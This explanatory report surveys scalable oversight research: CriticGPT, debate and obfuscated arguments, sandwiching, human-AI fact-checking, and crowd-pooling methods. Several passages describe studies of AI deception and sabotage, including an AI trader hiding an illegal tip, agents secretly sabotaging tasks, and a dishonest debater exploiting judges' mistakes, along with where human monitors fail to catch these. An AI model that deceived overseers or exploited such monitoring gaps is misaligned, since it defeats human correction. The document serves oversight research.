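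CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the human reviewers, who typically had five years of Python programming experience. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by recognising which criticisms were wrong.

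Whether an untrained person could tell if a criticism is real depends on the criticism. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A non-programmer can confirm this, because "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir". Other tasks required knowledge of particular Python libraries that even the contractors sometimes lacked, so a non-programmer would have to guess whether the criticism was real. For a crowd to judge criticisms, critics would need to support each claim with an example that people can check themselves.

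### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on debaters finding the flaws in each other's arguments. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments that contain a mistake neither debater can locate.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, but a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The opponent can use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and nobody knows a fast method for finding them. If the opponent has to challenge one claim, it will pick a true one 999 times out of 1,000.

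In this case the judge could rely on the quick test. The problem is serious when there is no such test and the opponent can only say that something must be wrong somewhere. If the judge ignores this complaint, false arguments can win, but if the judge accepts it, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. More judges would not help, because every step they looked at would probably seem fine.

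Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different game in which one debater, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. With the 1,000 ranges, it could give each claim a probability of 99.9 per cent. Each claim then looks almost certain, but together the probabilities imply that about one is false, so the argument fails. To defend the argument, the prover must show that some estimate is badly wrong, which it can't do if it can't tell the false claim from the true ones either.

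The mathematical guarantee depends on several assumptions. The debaters need comparable computing power, since otherwise the prover might find a pattern that the estimator misses. Correct answers must also have *stable* arguments, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the conclusion. The argument from 1,000 ranges would fail this condition even if the number were prime, because one false claim would change the conclusion. An honest prover would have to find a more stable argument, and some important truths may not have one.

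The judge must also be right about the small claims at the end. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic mistakes. The prover-estimator game's theoretical guarantee does not show that ordinary people would judge its final claims well.

### Who the judges were

| Study | Judges | What they lacked | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
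|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers who passed a reading test | Time to read the story | 68–72% | 72–74%, quotes only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | Time to study the story | 72% | 75%, quotes only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 student debaters, researchers and others | The story | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
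| Khan and colleagues | Best 21 of 30, after weeks of practice | The story | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people chosen for their beliefs | Expertise on COVID-19 | 70% | 60%, consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Members of the public, one case each | Knowledge of the subject | 58% | 49%, consultancy |

The two highest scores came from skilled or selected judges whose only disadvantage was not having a document. The evidence about untrained people comes mainly from the first study and the last two. In those studies, debate either did not help or left judges wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. CriticGPT's human partners were programmers, and the scaling analysis involved no human judges.

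Practice might explain some of the difference. When Khan and colleagues' judges were at least 75 per cent confident after reading a debate, they were right 94 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues' judges, including those who later discussed the case in groups, were right 74 per cent of the time when they were this confident. But the questions were also very different, and only Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotes.

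A game could offer players weeks of practice and promote the best of them, as Eyewire did. Khan and colleagues selected judges who often agreed with one another and explained their decisions well, without using the correct answers. An organiser could do the same for questions that nobody can yet answer, but selecting for agreement might remove a judge who noticed what the others missed.

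## Can untrained raters catch a strong AI's mistakes?

Judges in the debate experiments chose between answers that AIs or people had argued for, but a crowd of players might have the simpler job of marking an AI's outputs right or wrong. Two recent studies gave that job to hundreds of people without relevant training, using thousands of items with reference answers. People working alone caught a fair number of the AI's mistakes, but they usually caught fewer after seeing the AI's own answer. Except in fact-checking, researchers have found no dependable way to tell when the people are right and the AI is wrong.

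### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight before AI surpasses every expert. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would then check it. If a method keeps passing such tests, there is some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can check.

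*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, simplified version run at Anthropic. Five people answered exam questions, some at professional level. Another five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. They could chat with a language model that had access to the story.

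| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants found sensible ways to test the model. Some asked it about each answer option separately and cleared the conversation in between, so its earlier replies could not influence later ones. Others asked for a quote and then looked for it in the story.

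This was encouraging, but the test was easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tricks worked. The researchers used answer keys instead of experts. They also left out the best participant in each group, because those two had scored 84 and 89 per cent without help and so hardly counted as non-experts. Participants were also overconfident. When the four remaining exam participants jointly reported the highest confidence the scale allowed, they were still wrong 19 per cent of the time.

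### Fact-checking with an AI that knows when it is unsure

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues used a stronger AI and many more people. The task was to decide whether a chatbot's sentence was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Bard had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example would be the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae, from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three specially trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the reference answer.

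The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They measured the checker's confidence as the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict.

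The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time. Individually, the 475 people recruited through Prolific were right 75.1 per cent of the time on average. Their committee answer, the most common answer among those who judged the same sentence, was right 80.6 per cent of the time (an appendix gives 84.7 per cent). A company that had to choose between the AI and the people would therefore choose the AI.

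But the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers kept its verdict when more than 62 per cent of its attempts agreed and otherwise used the committee's answer. On the 280 sentences that went to committees, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the committees 71.3 per cent, a gain of about 30 correct answers. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3 per cent.

When people also saw search results and quotes that the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. The combination was wrong on 8.7 per cent of sentences, compared with 12.3 per cent for the AI alone, a reduction of more than a quarter. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which may slightly overstate the improvement, but the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

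### Why seeing the verdict made people worse

Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work. They measured over-reliance by comparing people's accuracy with and without the AI's help on the sentences it had got wrong. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences in three of the conditions.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
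|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the group's overall accuracy) |

When people could see the AI's verdict and reasoning, they moved towards its answer whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. These were the sentences on which people had least reason to trust the AI, because the rule had picked those on which it was least certain. It was wrong on about 40 per cent of them.

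Raters probably over-relied on the AI because checking a claim takes several minutes of reading, while a finished argument with citations gives them an answer straight away. They did so despite warnings, both in the tutorial and next to the AI's output, that it could be wrong. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80 per cent accuracy, but those who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning over-relied on them just as much.

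Raters who saw quotes had to decide for themselves what the quotes proved. The quotes could also be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Software had confirmed that each quote came from the web page, as in the most successful debate experiments. One of the nine conditions was a simple debate, with a full case for each verdict. It caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either, perhaps because the text was so long that people ignored it.

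### What practice changed

The researchers ran a third round with the same pool of people, many of whom had done the task before. Individual raters' accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided raters scored 74.1 per cent, up from 67.3 per cent in the second round.

The quotes no longer made a measurable difference, probably because practised raters could find good evidence themselves. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on these sentences to 70.0 per cent. Sending uncertain sentences to people still worked, and the combined accuracy with unaided committees was 90.3 per cent.

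This makes the earlier figure of 91.3 per cent harder to interpret. People from previous rounds could take part in that experiment, and individuals who saw the quotes scored 75.1 per cent on the uncertain sentences, hardly better than practised raters later scored alone. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement credited to the quotes.

The rise in unaided accuracy is probably the study's most hopeful result for game designers, because a game can offer far more practice than a few paid sessions. However, the researchers did not follow the same people from round to round, so some of the rise could be due to better raters coming back. Designers would also have to keep testing the help they offer, since help that suits a beginner may hold back a regular player.

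### Opportunity and risk

Fact-checking suits people unusually well because anyone can search the web. Xu and colleagues tried similar rules on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger test, with 3,957 items from tasks chosen for their relevance to safety. These included questions about whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction.

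The 416 raters came from a Prolific pool of people who do AI-related tasks. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI help, making 35,613 judgements in all. Unaided committees were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, 65.3 per cent. These totals are close, but the people and the AI often failed on different items:

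| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The *opportunity* is the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, where using the human answer would correct a mistake. The *risk* is the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right, where using the human answer would introduce one. Someone who always knew which answer to pick would be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent of items. On the remaining 22.0 per cent, both people and the AI were wrong.

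A rule for sending items to people changes the AI's accuracy by

change = opportunity items sent − risk items sent

with both measured as shares of all items. Sending everything to people would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5, leaving the result 2.8 points below the AI alone. A rule that sent half of the opportunity items and only a quarter of the risk items would gain about 6.4 points and lose 3.9, for an improvement of 2.5. People can therefore be useful even if they are less accurate than the AI, but only if the rule can tell the two kinds of item apart.

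Lucky guesses inflate the opportunity. On yes-or-no questions, flipping a coin would correct half of the AI's mistakes but also overturn half of its correct answers, so the opportunity means little without the risk. The same caution applies to one of the study's most favourable findings, that a perfect chooser would do better with Sonnet and people (79.1 per cent on the items held back for testing) than with Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (74.9 per cent). People's errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's did, but random guessing would also reduce the overlap.

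### Where people added most and least

The next table compares unaided committees with Sonnet on the held-back items. The opportunity and risk follow from the accuracy figures Shi and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | AI right | People right | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot refuse? | 78% | 85% | 10% | 4% |
| Is this AI's message deceptive? | 47% | 47% | 15% | 15% |
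| Facts that take a web search | 81% | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| Cultural knowledge | 73% | 71% | 11% | 13% |
| Is this AI agent sabotaging its task? | 69% | about 61% | 16% | about 24% |
| Which reply did the user prefer? | 53% | 46% | 17% | 24% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 49% | 40% | 11% | 21% |
| When should an AI treat groups differently? | 84% | 38% | 7% | 53% |

People did best on the household robot. Among short tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, they refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that people would have allowed. People also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. This is a good use for untrained judges, since most adults know what is dangerous in a kitchen. But only 11 people did all the unaided rating for the robot tasks, so the result may not hold for people in general.

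Untrained raters did worst on the questions about treating groups differently, which the researchers built from laws and medical sources. A person who doesn't know the law would struggle to guess when it requires different treatment. The held-out set had only 58 of these questions, but the gap was very large.

People corrected many of Sonnet's mistakes on deception, but they would also have introduced about as many on the deceptive messages and more than they corrected on the sabotage items. In one group of items, an AI that trades shares receives an illegal tip and then reports to its manager. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and the reverse happened with two. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, while people caught none that Sonnet missed. People therefore helped here by reducing false alarms, which would save investigators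 time, but a developer worried about a scheming AI would care more about the four deceptive reports that people missed.

The test's format may explain some of the people's success on cultural questions. Each question had four statements to mark true or false, and in 93 per cent of questions exactly one was true. When Sonnet marked several as true, people were right on 96 items that it got wrong, and wrong on only 23 that it got right. A rater who assumed that every question had exactly one true statement would have gained an advantage without knowing more about any culture.

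### How help removed the corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help designed to avoid earlier problems. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence in them. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Gemini also had to explain how each smaller question was relevant, so that the original question didn't get lost, as it had in Xu and colleagues' gardening example.

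| Committee accuracy | Three possible answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that AI got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items that AI got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Both methods made people much less useful as a check on the AI, even though overall accuracy barely changed with the first and rose slightly with the second. With the first method, the share of items on which people could have corrected the AI fell from 12.7 to about 7 per cent. People became better on the items that the AI already had right.

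In one example, a user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and it chose "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the correct reading, but also a plausible argument that the AI had told the truth, and two of the three raters who saw them chose the wrong answer. More generally, on deceptive messages where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but its list also included a correct one, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11 per cent of the time.

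The smaller questions could mislead raters even when the AI answered correctly. In one item, raters had to identify a Danish film director from the birth years of two other people. Gemini named the right director, but the raters saw only its smaller questions, some already filled in. Each of the three raters started from a different fact and chose a different wrong director.

These comparisons have weaknesses. The researchers have no record of assigning raters to the conditions at random. The assistants also could not search the web, although the AI models in the comparison could for the factual and cultural questions. This may help explain why the first method lowered accuracy on web-search facts by 26 points. But accuracy also fell on detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 and 84.9 per cent with the two methods.

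AI help can do more good than harm. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help with reviewing default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers sometimes followed wrong recommendations, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice. The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement in that study, so following its advice was usually sensible. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people saw the AI's advice on the items where the AI was weakest.

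Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking study, or having them answer before they see any advice. The second idea would suit a game well, because the software could lock in a player's first answer and score it. Neither idea has been tested on the cases that matter most, where the AI is confident but wrong.

### Rules for choosing between the human and the AI

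If help makes people copy the AI, an organiser could leave them unaided and choose between the human and AI answers afterwards. Shi and colleagues tried three main rules for choosing. One picked the answer from whichever side was more confident. Another used the human answer when the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off. The third used both confidence scores to estimate how likely each side was to be right. They tested the rules on 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources.

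The AI's confidence was only a rough guide to whether its answer was correct. When one of Sonnet's answers was correct and another was incorrect, its confidence was higher in the correct one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker guide, at 64 per cent. On some unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule that compared confidence kept that answer and lost 39 corrections that people had made. With Gemini, one rule learned to choose the AI's answer every time and missed all 418 available corrections.

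Some combinations did improve accuracy. With Sonnet and unaided people, the best rules raised it from 67.0 to 68.0 per cent on the held-back items, and from 81.2 to 86.2 per cent on facts that take a web search. The larger gain fits the earlier success with fact-checking. But Gemini alone scored 89.2 per cent on the same web-search questions, so a developer would have gained more accuracy by switching models than by recruiting people.

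The researchers also had an AI read each question and decide who should answer it, using patterns from Xu and colleagues' study. This did no better on average than using the AI for everything. They trained other rules on the internal workings of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, but none consistently beat using only the better source. The patterns that separate human strengths from AI strengths seem to differ from task to task, which makes a general rule hard to write.

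Rishub Jain, who led both this study and the fact-checking one, has since left Google DeepMind and co-founded Sampura Research, a non-profit that aims to find better ways to combine human and AI judges. In *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, its founders argue that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), they also plan a product that would let ordinary people report AI agents that seem to be going off course, but accept that AI may be the best judge of AI. Jain's hopes for human judges make his team's disappointing results more credible, since the researchers had reason to want a better rule.

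### How far the results carry

The AIs in these studies were not the strongest available. By late 2026, Gemini 1.5 Pro was several generations old, and Anthropic and Google had both released models more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct, and the ones it does make may be harder to spot.

Shi and colleagues also looked for tasks on which AI still struggled. They screened more than 40 sets of questions and rejected those on which a test model scored 70 per cent or more, including one about hidden flaws in code on which it scored 95.8 per cent. This was reasonable, because a study of corrections needs mistakes to correct. But it means that people would find a mistake to fix in less than 12.7 per cent of an AI's ordinary work.

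Most items offered a fixed set of answers, often just two, and people rating suspicious messages already knew that deception was the issue. The scores therefore don't measure whether raters can notice a problem on their own or explain it well enough for a developer to act. Someone reading a long record of an AI agent's work might have to do both.

Finally, the raters were paid, with the newer study advertising $15 for about an hour. They differed from both the dedicated players who became experts in Eyewire and the casual visitors who left after one puzzle. Players who practised for months might catch more mistakes than these raters did, especially on tasks where they could find out afterwards from the game whether they had been right. Nobody has yet run a comparable test with players.

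## When does pooling many judgements help, and how is quality controlled?

In the fact-checking study, committees of five or six people did better than one person but worse than the AI. Pooling can greatly improve on individual judgement if people are usually right and make different mistakes. But when most people believe something false, a larger crowd is more likely to give the wrong answer. Organisers have several ways to find and reward good raters, but these methods can't supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has.

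### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote should be right. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, choose between two answers, and that each has the same probability, p, of choosing correctly. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is:

P(n) = Σ [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

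Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right, and the sum covers every possible correct majority. In the fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. For five such raters, the terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.751³ × 0.249² + 5 × 0.751⁴ × 0.249 + 0.751⁵ ≈ 0.26 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.90

*Condorcet's jury theorem* states that if each member of a group independently has a better than 50 per cent chance of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent. If each member's chance is below 50 per cent, adding members makes the majority less reliable, and its accuracy approaches zero.

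| Each person's accuracy | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.1% | 90% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

People guessing between two options should be right half the time, so a crowd that is right only 40 per cent of the time has been misled, perhaps by a convincing falsehood in an AI's answer.

### Why real committees fall short

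The committees in the fact-checking study averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence but were right only 80.6 per cent of the time, whereas five independent raters should have reached about 90 per cent. Some of the gap arises because some sentences had fewer than five ratings and Jain and colleagues counted tied votes as "inaccurate". But even the higher committee figure in the study's appendix, 84.7 per cent, only about matches the 84.5 per cent that three independent raters should have reached.

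One likely reason is that raters shared errors. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people can make the same mistake without communicating. They may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. Two fact-checkers who type the same words into a search engine will probably read the same web pages, even if a secret ballot stops them from copying each other's answers.

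*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reviews research on pooled decisions, notes that social influence, such as copying, can amplify shared errors. A game should therefore record each player's answer before showing them anyone else's. Players could still discuss a case afterwards to share evidence that only one of them had found.

The other likely reason is that some sentences are much harder than others. Suppose that 70 per cent of sentences are easy, and each rater is right about them 90 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent are misleading, and each rater is right about them only 40 per cent of the time. Average accuracy is then 75 per cent, almost the same as in the study, but voting has opposite effects on the two kinds of sentence:

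| Sentences | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (70%) | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Misleading (30%) | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| All | 75% | 79% | 71% |

In this invented example, five raters do better than one, but 101 do worse than either. This happens even though the raters' errors on any particular sentence are independent, so independence alone isn't enough. A very large crowd gets a question right if a typical member is more likely to be right than wrong about it, and gets it wrong otherwise.

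Adding weaker raters can also reduce accuracy. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes equally with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right only 79 per cent of the time.

Individual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much pooling will help. In a later round of the fact-checking study, people who saw quotes found by the AI judged the sentences on which it was least certain. Individually they were right 75.1 per cent of the time, the same as the earlier raters on the full set, but their committees reached 84.5 per cent. Voting added about nine points in this later round and between five and ten in the earlier one, depending on which of the earlier committee figures is correct.

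### How many independent raters a crowd is worth

A formula from survey statistics estimates how much information a crowd loses when its members share errors. If n people give ratings, and r is the average correlation between two people's errors, the *effective crowd size* is:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation, r, is zero if raters make mistakes independently and one if they always go wrong on the same items. With r = 0.2, a thousand raters count as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about five independent ones. Recruiting more raters can never raise this effective size above 1/r.

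| Correlation between errors | 10 raters count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Panels of AI judges lose much of the benefit of pooling because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent in a simulation of independent judges with the same strengths and weaknesses. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

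Adding more models hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models also counted as only about two independent votes on similar tasks. The result varies with the models and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.21 among ten models that compared pairs of AI answers, which made the ten worth 3.5 independent votes. Asking one model the same question again adds even less. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model are worth between one and two independent ones.

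People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of task count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. With that correlation, a thousand people would count as about 6 to 12 independent ones. This is some of the best evidence for including people in a panel, but it probably overstates how independent their judgements are. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, so any mistake that most people make counted as correct.

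The formula also describes only how much a crowd's average answer varies by chance, not whether the crowd tends to be right. A crowd equivalent to five independent raters who are each right 40 per cent of the time will still be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

An organiser can try to reduce the correlation by choosing raters who differ from one another. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six for accuracy, with models ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were more varied and even slightly more accurate, because the best models had been making many of the same mistakes. A game that promotes only its highest scorers might similarly end up with players who all think alike.

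### Finding the reliable raters

The simplest form of quality control is to collect several ratings of each item. These *repeated labels* catch slips, such as clicking the wrong button, but do little about errors that people share. An organiser who wants a majority vote of three can ask two people first and a third only if they disagree, which gives the same result as asking all three. With independent raters as accurate as those in the fact-checking study, this would take an average of about 2.4 ratings per item instead of three.

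An organiser can learn who is reliable by mixing in *gold questions*, which have known answers and which contributors can't tell apart from the rest. DiagnosUs, the medical labelling app, does this. The measurement is imprecise unless each contributor answers many gold questions. On 20 of them, a contributor with a true accuracy of 75 per cent could easily score anything from 12 to 18. At the fact-checkers' average speed, those 20 questions would take 48 minutes of paid time and produce no new information about the AI.

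Gold questions also measure accuracy only on the kinds of question someone can already answer. In AI oversight, an organiser could plant flaws in AI outputs and count how many each player finds, much as OpenAI's contractors hid bugs in code to test CriticGPT. But a player who is good at spotting planted flaws may still miss the ones a capable AI produces on its own.

A *qualification test* screens people before they start. In the fact-checking study, participants had to answer every question correctly in a short quiz, which tested whether they understood the instructions but not whether they could check facts. Vaughan explains that an organiser on Mechanical Turk can admit only workers whose previous clients approved, say, 97 per cent of their work. This filter is easy to apply, but clients may have approved work without checking it.

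Testing people's knowledge is a better way to choose whose judgements to pool than asking them how much they know. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked 309 people to predict races in the 2018 US elections. A majority vote was right 79.1 per cent of the time when it included everyone who predicted a race, and 77.3 per cent when it included only people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. In a similar experiment on American football, a majority vote of all the students predicted 53.9 per cent of games correctly, while a majority vote of the top fifth on a football quiz predicted 59.0 per cent. However, a test can select people only for knowledge that its designer knows how to ask about.

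### Estimating reliability without known answers

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's reliability without any gold questions. Vaughan describes the steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability by comparing their ratings with the provisional answers.
3. Work out the most likely answer to each item again, giving more weight to reliable raters.
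4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

Suppose five people mark many sentences as accurate or inaccurate. In the second step, Ana and Ben match the provisional answers 90 per cent of the time, and the other three match them two-thirds of the time. On one sentence, Ana and Ben answer "inaccurate" and the other three answer "accurate", so a simple majority would choose "accurate".

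Ana and Ben are each right nine times for every mistake, so each of their votes multiplies the odds of their answer by nine. The other three are each right twice for every mistake, so each of their votes multiplies the odds of their answer by two. If both answers were equally likely initially, the odds are 9 × 9 = 81 for "inaccurate" against 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for "accurate". The method changes the answer to "inaccurate" and then estimates everyone's reliability again. The full version also keeps a separate error rate for each possible answer, so it can discount the "accurate" votes of someone who gives that answer to almost everything.

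The method fails if most people share a mistake, because the provisional answers are then wrong and people who answer correctly look unreliable and lose influence. It also treats people's errors as independent, so it can overrate answers that people agree on only because they made the same mistake. On one of Kohli's datasets, it scored 70.7 per cent against 72.0 for a simple majority, and on another it scored 89.5 per cent against 88.7. At best, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the AI panel and independent judges.

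More complicated methods may not be worth the extra effort. Many extensions exist, some of which allow for difficult items or different skills, but Vaughan reports that the original method held up fairly well in a comparison of 17 algorithms. *The hybrid confirmation tree* adds that even an unweighted majority is surprisingly hard to beat consistently. Weighting should help most when some raters are much better than others, which is likely in a game that anyone can join.

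### When the minority is right

Another method tries to detect when the majority is wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give the same answer. The organiser then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted, called the *surprisingly popular* answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed this method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* because ordinary votes favour widely shared information over specialist knowledge.

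Rutchick and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people choose east because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is actually about 86 miles further west. Suppose that 30 per cent of people know this, and that they expect only 15 per cent to agree with them. The other 70 per cent answer "east" and expect 90 per cent to agree, which leaves 10 per cent for "west". The average prediction for "west" is:

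0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

The actual share is 30 per cent, so "west" is surprisingly popular and wins, even though it lost the vote by more than two to one.

The inventors tested the rule on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. It has done less well in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the answer. In Rutchick and colleagues' football experiment, the rule predicted 51.4 per cent of games correctly using everyone's answers, compared with 53.9 per cent for a simple majority. Using only the answers of the top scorers on the quiz, it did slightly better than a majority, at 60.2 per cent compared with 59.0 per cent, a difference of two or three games.

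The rule could be useful for oversight when a few players notice a subtle flaw and realise that most people will miss it. If nobody sees the flaw, or if those who see it think it is obvious, the second question won't help.

### Letting strangers contribute to a proof

All of these methods estimate how much to trust people. The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, did not need such estimates because it used a proof checker on a very large scale.

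The project studied operations, which are rules for combining two things to get a third, as addition combines two numbers. An operation might obey the law that order doesn't matter, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, or the law that grouping doesn't matter, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). The participants took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for each ordered pair of different laws, whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. There were 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, such questions.

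The first law above does not imply the second. Averaging two numbers is a counterexample. It obeys the first law, because the average of 0 and 4 is the same as the average of 4 and 0. But it breaks the second, because averaging 0 with 0 and then averaging the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than fifty people contributed to the project, including some without graduate training in mathematics. Contributors claimed tasks on the project's website, worked on them by hand or with software, and submitted proofs in the language Lean. Software then checked each proof, and the organisers reviewed each submission before adding it. The project finished answering all its questions in April 2025.

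In earlier online collaborations, human moderators had to review and combine everyone's contributions, which would have been impossible with 22 million statements. In this project, people who barely knew each other could use one another's results. Many of their informal proofs contained serious errors, but a proof with an error could not pass Lean's check. One group trained a neural network on the results, and it could predict the answers with 99.7 per cent accuracy, but that would still leave about 66,000 wrong.

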